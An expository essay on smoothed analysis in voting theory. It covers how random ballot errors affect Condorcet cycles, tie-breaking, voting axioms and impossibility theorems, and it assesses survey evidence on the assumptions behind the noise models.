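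In all these calculations, errors affect each vote separately. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* considers voters who influence one another within communities, and finds that the result can be very sensitive to errors in the information people receive but very stable against errors in counting their votes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a million voters live in a thousand communities of a thousand people. Each person receives a private signal about which candidate is better, and the whole community votes for the candidate that most of its signals favour. The typical lead is over 30,000 votes, so miscounting 13% of the ballots would almost never change the winner. But errors in 13% of the signals would change the winner about a third of the time, as in the two-tier system, because a few wrong signals can tip a whole community.

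## What does a little random noise do to voting paradoxes and impossibility theorems?

Random errors can change who wins an election, but they can also remove a problem. Many of the awkward cases in social choice theory depend on an exact balance between groups of voters, and a few errors are enough to upset it. Smoothed analysis tests which problems depend on such a balance. The theorist starts with the worst possible profile, adds a little independent random error to every ballot, and calculates how likely the problem is to remain.

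### From algorithms to elections

Computer scientists developed this approach to explain the success of the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. The algorithm solves problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The algorithm moves from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step, until no further improvement is possible. It is quick in practice, but mathematicians have constructed problems on which, under almost every fixed rule for choosing the next corner, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

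Other researchers showed that the simplex method is quick on average when the problems are random, but real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. If T(x) is the time an algorithm takes on problem x, its performance has three measures:

- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all x
- average case: the mean of T(x) over random x
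- smoothed: the maximum, over all x, of the mean of T(x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed, and its standard deviation σ is a fraction of the size of the numbers in the problem. With almost no noise, the smoothed measure is the worst case, and with enough noise to swamp the original problem, it is the average case. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed time of the simplex method grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the noise gets smaller. Real data usually contain some error, so slow problems are unlikely to come up in practice. Their bound was very loose, since halving the noise multiplied it by 2³⁰, or about a billion. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) proved a bound that halving the noise multiplies by only about 1.4, and showed that hardly any improvement on this is possible.

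Average-case analyses of voting usually assume that every ranking is equally likely, which few people believe of any real electorate, and the results can depend heavily on that assumption. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies plurality elections in which voters keep switching their votes in response to the current tally until nobody gains by switching. If all rankings are equally likely, the switching raises total welfare on average. But suppose there are three candidates, and each voter has the rankings (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) with probability p each, and (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) with probability ½ − p each. With an even number of voters, the switching then raises expected welfare if p is between 1/3 and 0.4, and lowers it if p is above 0.4.

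### When cycles disappear

In the model that Xia proposed in 2020, an imaginary adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each voter from a permitted set Π. Each voter's ballot is then a random draw from their distribution, independent of everyone else's. If Π contains a Mallows distribution around every possible ranking (with φ, as before, setting the amount of noise), choosing a distribution amounts to choosing the voter's true ranking. The smoothed likelihood of a property X, such as the absence of a Condorcet cycle, is

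min over π₁, …, πₙ in Π of Pr[X holds on the resulting profile].

Xia thinks the worst-case standard may still suit political elections, which are rare and important. Xia intends the smoothed model for frequent, low-stakes group decisions, many of them made with software that learns people's preferences.

Xia's first theorem shows that, as the electorate grows, the adversary's best chance of producing a Condorcet cycle either falls exponentially or does not approach zero. The chance falls exponentially if no mixture of the distributions in Π has a cycle in its majorities, counting ties as possible links in a cycle. Otherwise, it does not approach zero.

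Suppose every voter's true ranking is either A, B, C or B, A, C, and φ is 0.15. Each voter then ranks A above C at least 87% of the time, and the same goes for B above C. No matter how the adversary divides the voters between the two rankings, C loses heavily to both rivals, so a large electorate almost never has a cycle. In such cases majority comparison produces a proper collective ranking, and Arrow's theorem does not prevent this. The simplest such case is an electorate whose votes scatter around one shared ranking. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) uses Mallows models of this type to illustrate a method for calculating how often a Condorcet winner exists as the number of voters grows.

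If the adversary can use all six rankings of three candidates, it can split the electorate equally among ABC, BCA and CAB, and the paradox then persists despite the noise.

### Breaking ties fairly

Xia's second theorem concerns the impossibility of satisfying anonymity and neutrality while always choosing a single winner. With three candidates, the impossibility arises from profiles in which renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike then has no basis for choosing among the three.

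Perfect symmetry requires four exact matches. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must be equally common, which takes two matches, and the other three rankings must also be equally common, which takes two more. After random noise, the chance that two large counts match exactly is at most roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. The chance of four independent matches is therefore at most roughly proportional to 1/n². Xia proved that no rule can do better than this if the adversary can use every ranking.

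Common ways of breaking ties do much worse. Alphabetical order violates neutrality, and following one chosen voter's ballot violates anonymity, whenever two leading candidates tie, which takes only one coincidence. Xia proposed a better method, which breaks the tie using the most common ranking among those whose number of ballots no other ranking shares. It fails only if every ranking's count matches another's, which takes at least three coincidences among the six rankings of three candidates.

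| Tie-breaking method, three candidates | Coincidences needed for a failure | Fall in the failure rate with 100 times as many voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabetical order or one chosen voter | 1 | 10-fold |
| Most common ranking with a unique count | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Best possible | 4 | 10,000-fold |

Nora's second ballot put B first, which left A and B tied under plurality with 8 first places each. The 21 ballots were then 1 for A, B, C; 7 for A, C, B; 8 for B, C, A; and 5 for C, B, A. B, C, A is the most common ranking whose count no other ranking shares, so Xia's method elects B.

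Later work removed the dependence on a noise model. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia 2022) constructs rules that satisfy all three conditions on every profile where any rule can. These rules therefore have the best possible chance of success whatever distribution the ballots come from, even if voters' errors are correlated. When voters rank all the candidates, finding the winner takes polynomial time. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia 2024) gives a somewhat slower algorithm for ballots that list only some candidates or approve a set of them. The algorithm also checks whether the three conditions hold on the profile at hand, which in many settings is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

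In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) proved a general version of the impossibility that covers chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as elections. If two competitors are interchangeable in the data, no rule can rank one above the other without using something arbitrary, such as a lottery or alphabetical order. In a smoothed election, the voters' own errors act as the lottery. If three equal blocks of voters form a perfect cycle, plurality, Borda and veto all start with a three-way tie. After the noise, one candidate usually wins outright, which satisfies the axiom requiring a single winner, but each of the three is equally likely to win by chance.

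### Satisfying an axiom after noise

Flanigan and colleagues extended the approach to more axioms, using a slightly simpler model. The adversary fixes a starting profile P, and every ballot then receives noise of the same form. The amount of noise φ runs from 0, which leaves the ballots unchanged, to 1, which makes them completely random. S_φ(P) is the noisy profile, and a profile is bad if the voting rule breaks the axiom there.

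A rule smoothed-satisfies an axiom if, for every φ above 0,

max over P of Pr[S_φ(P) is bad] ≤ f(n, φ),

where f(n, φ) falls to zero as n grows. The same limit must also hold for any larger amount of noise. In words, even the most troublesome starting profile almost certainly stops being a problem once the electorate is large enough.

A rule smoothed-violates an axiom if some starting profile P and some φ above 0 exist such that, with z copies of P,

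Pr[S_φ′(zP) is bad] ≥ 1 − f(zn) for every φ′ from 0 to φ,

where f again falls to zero as the electorate grows. In words, some problem survives all sufficiently small amounts of noise.

A rule could in principle meet neither definition, because a violation need only persist under small amounts of noise, while satisfaction must hold for every amount above zero. This does not happen for any of the rules and axioms that Flanigan and colleagues study.

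### Thin boundaries and solid regions

Geometry helps explain which problems survive noise. We can describe a profile by the share of voters who submit each ranking. With three candidates there are six shares that add up to one, so each profile is a point in a five-dimensional space. Nearly every standard voting rule divides this space into regions with flat boundaries, and the result is the same throughout each region.

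Noise moves the point by a predictable amount, which depends on φ and the starting profile but not on the number of voters, n. It also scatters the point at random around its new position, and this scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If the bad profiles fill a solid region, the adversary can start with a profile well inside it. When φ is small enough, the predictable shift from the noise doesn't carry the profile out. The random scatter around that shift becomes negligible as the electorate grows, so the failure becomes almost certain.

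If the bad profiles instead all lie on a boundary, as exact ties usually do, the adversary can put the average position after noise exactly on that boundary. But the boundary has no thickness, so random variation nearly always moves the actual profile off it. If a million voters split evenly and err 13% of the time, the lead has a standard deviation of about 670 votes, and the chance of an exact tie is about 0.12%.

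Manipulation by small groups also happens only near a boundary. Ten voters who switch sides together change the lead by 20 votes, and in the same election the lead is that small about 2.5% of the time. A thousand voters change it by 2,000, enough to overturn the lead more than 99% of the time. The dividing line is therefore about √n voters. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, under every standard rule, groups much smaller than this can almost never change the result of a large election. So small groups can seldom gain by misreporting their preferences, staying home, or ranking a candidate lower to help that candidate win.

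The table shows their results for four axioms whose failures fill regions and two that mostly fail only near boundaries. Besides Condorcet consistency, the axioms are:

- **Majority:** a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first wins.
- **Consistency:** if the electorate divides into groups that all elect the same candidate, that candidate wins overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if A wins, no change to the ballots that leaves every voter's order of A and B intact can make B the winner.
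- **Single winner:** the rule does not produce a tie.
- **Small-group stability:** no group much smaller than √n can change the result.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Copeland gives a candidate one point for each rival beaten and half a point for each tie. "Always" means that the rule satisfies the axiom on every profile, "survives" means that failures persist under a little noise, and "fades" means that failures become rare as the electorate grows.

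| Rule | Condorcet | Majority | Consistency | Irrelevant alternatives | Single winner | Small groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | survives | always | always | survives | fades | fades |
| Borda, veto and other points rules | survives | survives | always | survives | fades | fades |
| Minimax | always | always | survives | survives | fades | fades |
| Kemeny | always | always | survives | survives | fades | fades |
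| Copeland | always | always | survives | survives | survives | fades |

If a rule violates one of the first four axioms, adding noise never fixes the problem. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that this is because the rules and axioms are simple. On their account, a simple rule treats similar profiles similarly, so a rule that fails an axiom on one profile also fails it on neighbouring profiles.

Two groups of voters are enough to make Borda violate the majority axiom. Suppose 60% rank the candidates A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, but Borda elects B, whom no one ranks last. After Mallows noise with φ = 0.15, about 52% of a large electorate still rank A first, and B still wins.

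Whether noise removes a voting failure depends on how much noise there is. In the 21-ballot election, plurality elects A although C beats both rivals head to head. In a large electorate with the same proportions, A still wins narrowly at φ = 0.15, when about 33.7% of voters put A first, 33.3% B and 33.0% C. The three shares are exactly equal at φ = 1/6, and with more noise than that C wins. A voter with φ = 1/6 would flip between neighbouring candidates 24.5% of the time, which is close to the 23% that Jenke and King measured. The failure survives more noise in other profiles. If 40% of voters rank the candidates A, C, B, 35% B, C, A and 25% C, B, A, plurality wrongly elects A until φ reaches 0.25.

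### A cycle that survives

Suppose three equal blocks of voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, as in Condorcet's paradox. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If Mallows noise with φ = 0.15 is applied to each voter's ranking, the expected share who put A above B falls to about 59%.

In two of the blocks A stands directly above B, and these voters keep that order 87.0% of the time. In the block that ranks B first and A last, 3.6% of voters put A above B by mistake. The average over the three blocks is

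(87.0% + 87.0% + 3.6%) / 3 = 59.2%.

By symmetry, the majorities for B over C and for C over A are the same size. The noise cuts each majority from 66.7% to 59.2% but reverses none, so the cycle remains. Even with 300 voters, the chance that the noise breaks the cycle is less than one in 10,000.

More noise does not help. For any φ, the majority's share exceeds one half by

(1 − φ)(1 − φ + φ²) / (6(1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)),

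which is positive whenever φ is less than 1. At φ = 0.5 each majority is still 52.4%, so in a large enough electorate the cycle survives any amount of Mallows noise short of completely random voting.

Flanigan and colleagues prove a version that does not depend on the Mallows model. To reverse one of the three majorities, at least a sixth of all voters must switch their order of the two candidates. Every profile close enough to the three equal blocks therefore has a cycle too, so profiles with cycles are not isolated cases.

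The same cycle explains Copeland's unusual entry in the table. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie with one point. The tie lasts as long as the cycle does, whatever the exact vote counts.

Completely random voting removes this cycle but creates others by chance, about 8.8% of the time with three candidates. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of options grows. Such a cycle may involve only unpopular options and still leave a Condorcet winner.

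### Why drastic errors set the pace

Results about large electorates are useful only if real electorates are large enough. For problems that lie on a boundary, the general bound on the chance of failure is proportional to

1 / (√n × p^1.5),

where p is the probability of the least likely noisy ranking, usually a complete reversal of the voter's true order. If p is ten times smaller, the electorate must be a thousand times larger to keep the same guarantee. In the Mallows model with five candidates and φ = 0.15, p is about three in a billion, so the bound is no use with fewer than about 10²⁵ voters.

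The weakness might come from the bound rather than the elections, so Flanigan and colleagues derived separate results for the Mallows model. They found that the voting rule matters a great deal, because the errors needed to break a tie differ from rule to rule.

Under veto, the tie can be hard to break. Suppose there are six candidates and every voter puts X and Y in the top two places, in either order. Nobody ranks X or Y last, so they tie with no vetoes. The tie breaks only if some voter moves X or Y from the top two places to last. At φ = 0.15, this happens on about one ballot in 2,000. With 100 voters, the chance that it never happens is about 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95%, so the tie survives at least that often.

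Under plurality, a tie between X and Y requires half the voters to put X first and half to put Y first. Swapping first and second place is the easiest mistake to make, so noise breaks this tie quickly. The next table shows the approximate chance that a tie remains when both rules start from this evenly split profile.

| Voters | Plurality | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 65% |
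| 10,000 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 6% |

Both columns eventually fall at the same rate, but veto needs about 900 times as many voters to reach the same chance of a tie.

Minimax is also slow. In the profile that Flanigan and colleagues use for minimax, the result depends on one head-to-head contest between two candidates who are half the list apart on every ballot. With six candidates, that is three places, and at φ = 0.15 a voter reverses the pair only 0.8% of the time, compared with 13% for adjacent candidates.

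In general, the number of voters that plurality and Borda need grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, while for veto and minimax it grows exponentially. With six candidates, reducing φ from 1/5 to 1/10 calls for at most about twice as many voters under plurality or Borda to keep a similar chance of a single winner. Minimax needs at least 8 times as many, and veto at least 2⁴, or 16, times as many. (A footnote in the paper gives 2⁴ as 32, which is a slip.)

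Part of the contrast comes from holding φ fixed while adding candidates. In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024), Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy warn that the same φ has different effects in short and long rankings. At φ = 0.15, about 10% of pairs are in the wrong order in a ranking of three, but only about 3% in a ranking of ten. With six candidates, φ has to be about 0.25 to put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. The chance that 100 voters all keep X and Y out of last place is then 69%, compared with 95% at φ = 0.15. Veto is still far slower than plurality, but the size of the gap depends on which measure of noise stays constant.

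### Escaping the impossibility theorems

Several impossibility theorems lose their force once failures near a boundary count as harmless. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for example, shows that under any non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under smoothed analysis, plurality, Borda and other familiar rules avoid this problem in large electorates, but only because a single ballot, honest or not, seldom changes the result.

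Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with enough candidates and voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes gives a voter a reason not to vote. Noise removes this conflict in the same way, because one voter's absence can change the winner only near a boundary.

Flanigan and colleagues found a rule that escapes Arrow's theorem under smoothed analysis, even though every rule in the table violates independence of irrelevant alternatives across whole regions. In the version of the theorem for choosing a winner, no rule for three or more candidates can satisfy that axiom, elect any candidate whom everybody ranks first, and avoid having a dictator. Their rule elects the first voter's favourite on every profile except an arbitrary one, where it elects somebody else.

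Arrow defines a dictator as a voter whose favourite wins on every profile. The single exception means the first voter is not a dictator, so the rule passes that test even without noise. The rule can violate the requirement about unanimous favourites only on the exceptional profile. It can violate independence on more profiles, but only if there is a pair of candidates that every voter ranks in the same order as on the exceptional profile. With three candidates and φ = 0.15, a voter's noisy ballot ranks a pair in a given order at most 96.4% of the time. The chance that a thousand voters all match is less than one in a trillion.

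This escape relies on a loophole in the definition, since the first voter still decides practically every election. Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, local non-dictatorship, which requires that on every profile, each voter could cast some ballot whose first choice would lose. The near-dictatorship fails this condition on almost every profile. Flanigan and colleagues leave open whether any rule can avoid the stronger version of the theorem when noise is added.

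Xia's result on cycles gives a more substantial escape, but only for electorates whose true preferences rule out cycles in the first place.

### Judging the winner by the original preferences

In all these results, the axioms apply to the noisy ballots, not to the preferences behind them. If errors break a tie, the election counts as a success even if the voters really like the winner less than another candidate. Alipour and Goyal use a similar setup, in which an adversary chooses how much each voter values each candidate and independent noise is then added, but they judge the winner by the original values. By this standard, Copeland, like Borda, does better with noisy ballots than with perfect ones.

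Noise helps in Alipour and Goyal's model because voters with weaker preferences make more errors. Suppose 60% of voters value B at 0.55 and A at 0.50, while the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 0. A has more than twice B's total value, but B wins by 60 to 40 if everyone votes accurately. With Plackett–Luce noise and the model's precision parameter, β, set at 5, B's supporters rank B above A only 56% of the time because they hardly care, while A's supporters rank A above B 99% of the time. In a large electorate, A then wins by about 66 to 34.

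At this level of noise, Alipour and Goyal's bound guarantees that the Borda or Copeland winner has at least about a fifth of the best candidate's total value. The guarantee gets weaker as ballots become more accurate, since an accurate ranking shows which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much.

This advantage disappears if errors don't depend on the strength of a preference. If every voter in the example marks the wrong name 13% of the time, B still wins, with 57% of the vote.

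## Does the evidence justify the assumptions of the noise models?

Flanigan and colleagues defend the realism of their model in one sentence, where they treat it as settled that small shocks can alter what people prefer, both in everyday life and during elicitation. They cite three works. Dillman and Christian describe how survey answers change depending on whether the survey is conducted by telephone, on paper or online. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts which way choices shift when a gamble's outcomes look like losses instead of gains. Lee and colleagues counted circular choices among electronic gadgets.

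All three works support the sentence, because they show that reported preferences change easily. They support the model less well, because Flanigan and her co-authors add random error to ballots, and of the three works only the gadget study measured random error. The other two mainly report systematic shifts.

Xia points out that psychologists and economists routinely assume independent noise. But those researchers also have methods for correlated errors, and use them when respondents share a classroom or a village. Xia also suggests thinking of the adversary as a manipulator who wants to control what voters report but can do so only with some probability. That describes a campaign that works on voters one at a time, but not a single advertisement that may succeed or fail with everybody at once.

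The two models do not assume quite the same things:

| Assumption | Flanigan and colleagues | Xia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters err independently | Yes | Yes |
| All voters have the same noise | Yes | No |
| The noise favours no candidate | Yes | Only in a weaker sense |
| Every ranking is possible | For the general results on ties | Yes |
| Each voter has a starting ranking | Yes | A probability distribution is enough |

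### Do voters err independently?

Many causes of flips affect each voter separately. People change their answers more often when they are rushed, worried about money or distracted. Totals also tend to be steadier than individual answers. In the 1980 panel on relations with Russia, half of the respondents changed category between January and June, yet the share who wanted to cooperate rose by only 2 points and the share who wanted to be tougher fell by only 4. If most of the changes had had a common cause, they would have gone mostly in one direction.

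This comparison can reveal a common cause only if it was present in one month and absent in the other. The questions were worded the same way both times, so any effect of the wording was present in both totals. Flip rates also miss causes that were present both times, so they cannot show that voters' errors are independent.

Studies that give different versions to different groups can detect shared errors, and they often do. Pew Research Center compared telephone and web answers and found differences of at least seven percentage points on 21 questions. Seven of these asked for ratings of political figures, and for all seven, very negative ratings were less common on the telephone. One explanation is that people dislike sounding harsh to an interviewer. *More positive or more extreme?* combines 18 experiments that compared telephone interviews with other methods. People on the telephone gave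 extremely positive answers more often, but not extremely negative ones, whereas carelessness would have added answers at both ends of the scale.

Errors can also spread from person to person. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Xia's paper, thought independent noise might be unrealistic for voters in a network, but was content to leave the problem to a later paper. The flip-rate studies provide no evidence on this because their respondents were mostly strangers answering alone online.

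### Independent and shared errors in the same race

Suppose 10,000 people vote, 5,200 of whom prefer B and 4,800 C. If each marks the wrong name 13% of the time, independently, B's expected share is

0.52 × 0.87 + 0.48 × 0.13 = 51.5%.

About 1,300 ballots carry the wrong name, which shrinks B's lead from 400 votes to about 296, with random variation of about 67 votes either way. C would win only if the variation were more than four times its typical size, which happens less than once in 100,000 elections.

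Now suppose that nobody makes a random error, but something about the ballot moves 2.5% of the electorate, or 250 voters, from B to C. B gets 49.5% and loses by 100 votes. This shift is about as large as the average gain from being listed first in the Ohio races where name order mattered. The same percentage shift would also reverse the result among ten million voters. If voters make independent errors as well, B's lead is already smaller, so a shift of about 1.5 points is enough to reverse the result.

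Random noise does not protect the result against a shift of this size. Under noise, groups much smaller than the square root of the electorate can almost never change the result. But with 10,000 voters the square root is 100, and this shift moves 250.

Real errors are probably partly shared. Count a vote for B as +1 and a vote for C as −1, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two voters' deviations from their expected votes. It is positive if the two tend to err towards the same candidate. With n voters, the random variation in B's average lead per voter is

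0.67 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n),

where 0.67 is the variation in a single vote at a 13% error rate. When ρ is zero, the variation keeps shrinking as the electorate grows. Otherwise it never falls below 0.67 × √ρ. The table applies this to the same race, assuming that the total is roughly normally distributed. The second column shows the typical size of the shared push in percentage points of the vote.

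| Correlation between two voters | Typical shared push | Chance B loses, 10,000 voters | Chance B loses, 1 million voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 33% | 33% |

A correlation of 0.001 is far too weak to notice by comparing pairs of voters, but it still gives B a 9% chance of losing. With a hundred times as many voters, that chance falls only to 8%.

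The results about ties hold up much better. If a shared push affects the whole electorate and voters then make independent errors, those errors can still break a tie, whatever the push. A random push makes ties rarer. With a million evenly split voters, adding a random push with a typical size of one percentage point cuts the chance of an exact tie from 0.12% to about 0.004%, because the lead now varies by about 20,000 votes instead of 670. A tie is sure to last only if voters' errors are completely shared. For example, if every voter swaps the same two names, an even split stays even.

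The theorems about ties therefore need only some of the error in each ballot to be independent, but the idea that errors leave the right candidate in front depends on nearly all of it being independent.

### Does everyone have the same noise?

The model of Flanigan and colleagues adds the same kind and amount of noise to every voter's ranking. They call this a mild restriction and adopt it mainly to simplify the exposition. But real respondents are not equally noisy. In Jenke and King's surveys, the youngest people flipped their answers about 27.5% of the time and the oldest about 16.5%. Noise also depends on the options. In their pooled experiments, Lee and colleagues found that people chose more consistently among gadgets that provoked a stronger emotional response.

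Unequal noise can change a winner even if all errors are independent. If everyone in an age group has the same chance of an error, the flip rates correspond to error rates of about 16.5% for the youngest and 9.1% for the oldest. Suppose that everybody who prefers B is young and everybody who prefers C is old. B's expected share in the 52–48 race is then

0.52 × 0.835 + 0.48 × 0.091 = 47.8%,

so C wins, and a larger electorate only makes this more certain.

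Real parties do not divide so neatly by age. If 60% of B's supporters and 40% of C's are young, and the rest are old, the two groups' error rates differ by only 1.5 points and B still wins with just under 51%. Overturning a 52–48 lead takes a gap of about 3 points, such as error rates of 14.5% among B's supporters and 11.5% among C's. A smaller gap can overturn a narrower lead.

The adversary in Xia's framework can give each voter a different distribution, so the theorems about ties allow for unequal noise. But unequal noise weakens predictions of how far noise moves a profile, such as the amount of Mallows noise at which plurality stops electing the wrong candidate.

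### Does the noise favour a candidate?

Flanigan and colleagues assume that noise affects all candidates alike. Relabelling the candidates on a ballot and then adding noise must give the same probabilities as adding the noise and then relabelling. If voters who rank A just above B swap the two 13% of the time, voters who rank B just above A must also swap them 13% of the time.

The election evidence contradicts the assumption that errors treat all candidates equally. On an unrotated ballot, slips tend to favour the candidate at the top. On the butterfly ballot, a common misreading turned votes for Gore into votes for Buchanan but left votes for Bush unaffected. One voter's slip did not cause another's, so for anyone who knew the layout, the errors were independent but lopsided. For someone who did not know the layout, the errors were correlated, because one misplaced vote would have been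 evidence of others. A fixed ballot layout therefore counts against the assumption of equal treatment as much as against independence.

Xia's weaker condition applies to the whole set of distributions available to the adversary. If the set contains noise that favours A, it must also contain mirror-image noise that favours B. The adversary can still give every voter the noise that favours A. A ballot layout with a known bias therefore fits this model, and the theorem on breaking ties still applies.

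Some shared shifts affect all candidates equally. If talking to an interviewer made people rate every politician more kindly by the same amount, nobody's ranking would change. The effect would matter more under approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like, because kinder voters would approve more of them. Pew Research Center found that all seven political figures received fewer very negative ratings by telephone. This could be a shift of this type, but only if the effect was about equally large for each figure.

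Random error inside a person's head can also bias their judgements. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, the brain represents information imprecisely because its resources are limited, and it compensates in a roughly Bayesian way, by combining each impression with what it already expects. This reduces errors on average but pulls judgements towards the expectation.

Suppose a voter would rate an unfamiliar candidate at 70 out of 100 if she saw him clearly, and a familiar one at 65. She expects candidates to be worth about 50, give or take 10, and her impression of the unfamiliar candidate is also off by about 10. Her best estimate of him weights the expectation and the impression equally, so it averages 60 and varies by about 5. She sees the familiar candidate clearly, so she rates him at 65.

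She will rank the familiar candidate first about 84% of the time, although she would prefer the other if she knew him better. Other voters with the same expectation will lean the same way, even if their impressions are independent. In a Mallows model, by contrast, a voter ranks any two candidates in their true order at least half the time. This difference is serious because elections include both well-known and obscure candidates. The example's numbers are only illustrative.

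### Is every ranking possible?

The general theorems about ties require that noise can turn any ranking into any other. Flanigan and colleagues make this assumption but doubt it, at least in its stronger form, where a drastic change has more than a tiny probability. The kidney studies support their doubt, because people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when the choice was easy.

Unlike small shocks, carelessness can drastically change a voter's ranking. Someone who ranks at random may write down any order, including the exact reverse of their preferences. Atsusaka and Kim estimated that nearly a third of responses to one survey's ranking question were random, though the share on real ballots is probably much smaller.

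Suppose 1% of voters rank the candidates at random and the rest follow a Mallows model with φ = 0.15. With five candidates there are 120 rankings, so the chance of a complete reversal is at least 0.01 / 120, or about 8 in 100,000, compared with 3 in a billion without the random voters. The general bound on ties improves greatly but is still useful only with more than a trillion voters.

Actual ties are easier to break than the bound suggests. The table shows the approximate chance that the earlier tie under veto survives, where everybody puts X and Y in the top two of six places.

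| Voters | Mallows noise only | With 1% ranking at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 6% |

A careless voter puts X or Y last on one ballot in three and a careful voter on about one in 2,000, so a few careless voters break most of the ties.

Noisy voters help break a tie only if their rankings vary. Donkey voters rank the candidates in the order they are listed, so they all submit the same ranking if everyone gets the same ballot. If X and Y are at the top of that ballot, donkey voters never rank either of them last, and the tie between X and Y is no easier to break.

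The assumption that every ranking has some minimum chance of appearing on a given person's ballot is even harder to justify when there are many candidates. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so the average probability of a ranking is less than one in three million, and nobody could check by observation that each ranking meets the minimum. The theorems assume a fixed number of candidates and a growing electorate, which suits a contest with three or four candidates better than one with ten.

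### Is there a true ranking to disturb?

Models that start from a voter's own ranking assume that the voter has a stable ranking beneath the noise. The kidney studies give this assumption some support, because for each repeated pair many people gave the same answer every time, and most of the others clearly leaned one way. Jenke and King argue that people have real preferences about major issues. They point out that deliberate attempts to change minds usually fail, and that researchers have repeatedly found the same patterns in public opinion over three-quarters of a century.

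Stable opinions on major issues do not show that each voter has a complete ranking of candidates. An indifferent voter has no strict ranking to report, and someone who forms an answer while reading the ballot may have no ranking until then. Someone who chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on another may have two conflicting rankings. Jenke and King concede that data on repeated answers cannot distinguish lasting dispositions from judgements that people form when asked.

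One alternative is to let the voter's underlying preference be circular. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* represents both the truth and the noisy reports as separate verdicts on each pair of candidates, which need not form a ranking. Noise can reverse each verdict independently of the others. Unlike the Mallows model, this model does not have to start again when a report contains a cycle, so it is easier to work with. According to the paper, Young's analysis of Condorcet seems to use this version, although Young intended voters to have rankings.

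The pairwise model suits a survey that asks about one pair at a time. But if people have true rankings and a 13% error rate, the model implies more than twice as many cycles as Lee and colleagues found in choices among gadgets.

Xia's model avoids much of the difficulty because it needs only a probability distribution over rankings for each voter. The distribution can give substantial weight to both positions for Zaller and Feldman's teacher, who sincerely wanted more spending in May and less in June, and also for someone who is indifferent and tosses a coin. The mathematics is the same whether we call the variation error, ambivalence or changing moods.

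What an election result means depends on whether there is a true ranking behind the reported preferences. If there is, one can ask whether the election chose the candidate voters really prefer. Otherwise, a voting rule can only respond sensibly to what people reported that day.

### How much the models need to assume

Flanigan and colleagues write that their model "goes so minimally beyond the worst case" that noise should remove a problem only if the bad profiles are truly isolated. For this purpose, a model needs only a small amount of unpredictable noise, and need not predict how real people will misreport their preferences. The surveys show plenty of such noise. Even by the lower estimate, 13% of answers depart from the person's usual one, and any fixed amount above zero eventually removes the ties.

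The results also hold for many kinds of noise. The general theorems of Flanigan and her co-authors cover the Mallows model, a version of the Plackett–Luce model and many other models. Another NeurIPS reviewer praised Xia's paper for covering a broad family of distributions instead of assuming a specific formula. Evidence that people's errors do not follow the Mallows formula therefore does little to weaken the general results, though it matters for the numbers of voters calculated from that formula.

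The negative results rely on even weaker assumptions. A profile well inside a region of bad profiles stays there after any small enough disturbance, whether shared or independent. For example, the cycle with three equal blocks of voters still has majorities of about 59% after Mallows noise with φ = 0.15. In a large electorate, a shared shift would break this cycle only if it moved more than 9% of the voters on one of the three pairs, and few of the ballot-order effects were that large.

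The assumption that voters err independently is harder to defend as a harmless simplification. Flanigan and her co-authors call it a "strong assumption" and say that it is central to their proofs and earlier ones. The proofs rely on it because it makes the number of ballots of each kind a sum of many separate random draws, so standard theorems give its approximate distribution in a large electorate. Those theorems no longer apply if voters can influence one another in arbitrary ways. The researchers suggest that a model might rule out drastic changes of opinion and in return allow some dependence between voters, but they leave that model to future work.

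### Other ways to model errors

The simplest model with correlated errors has two stages. A push of random size first moves all voters towards one candidate by the same amount, and each voter then errs independently. The table for the 52–48 race uses this model. The model's main advantage is that researchers can estimate the size of the push from ballot experiments and from elections that rotate the names. If being listed first is worth one or two points, the plausible correlations are around 0.001 or a little higher. The model's weakness is that a single push is a crude description of a country where voters read different news and talk to different people.

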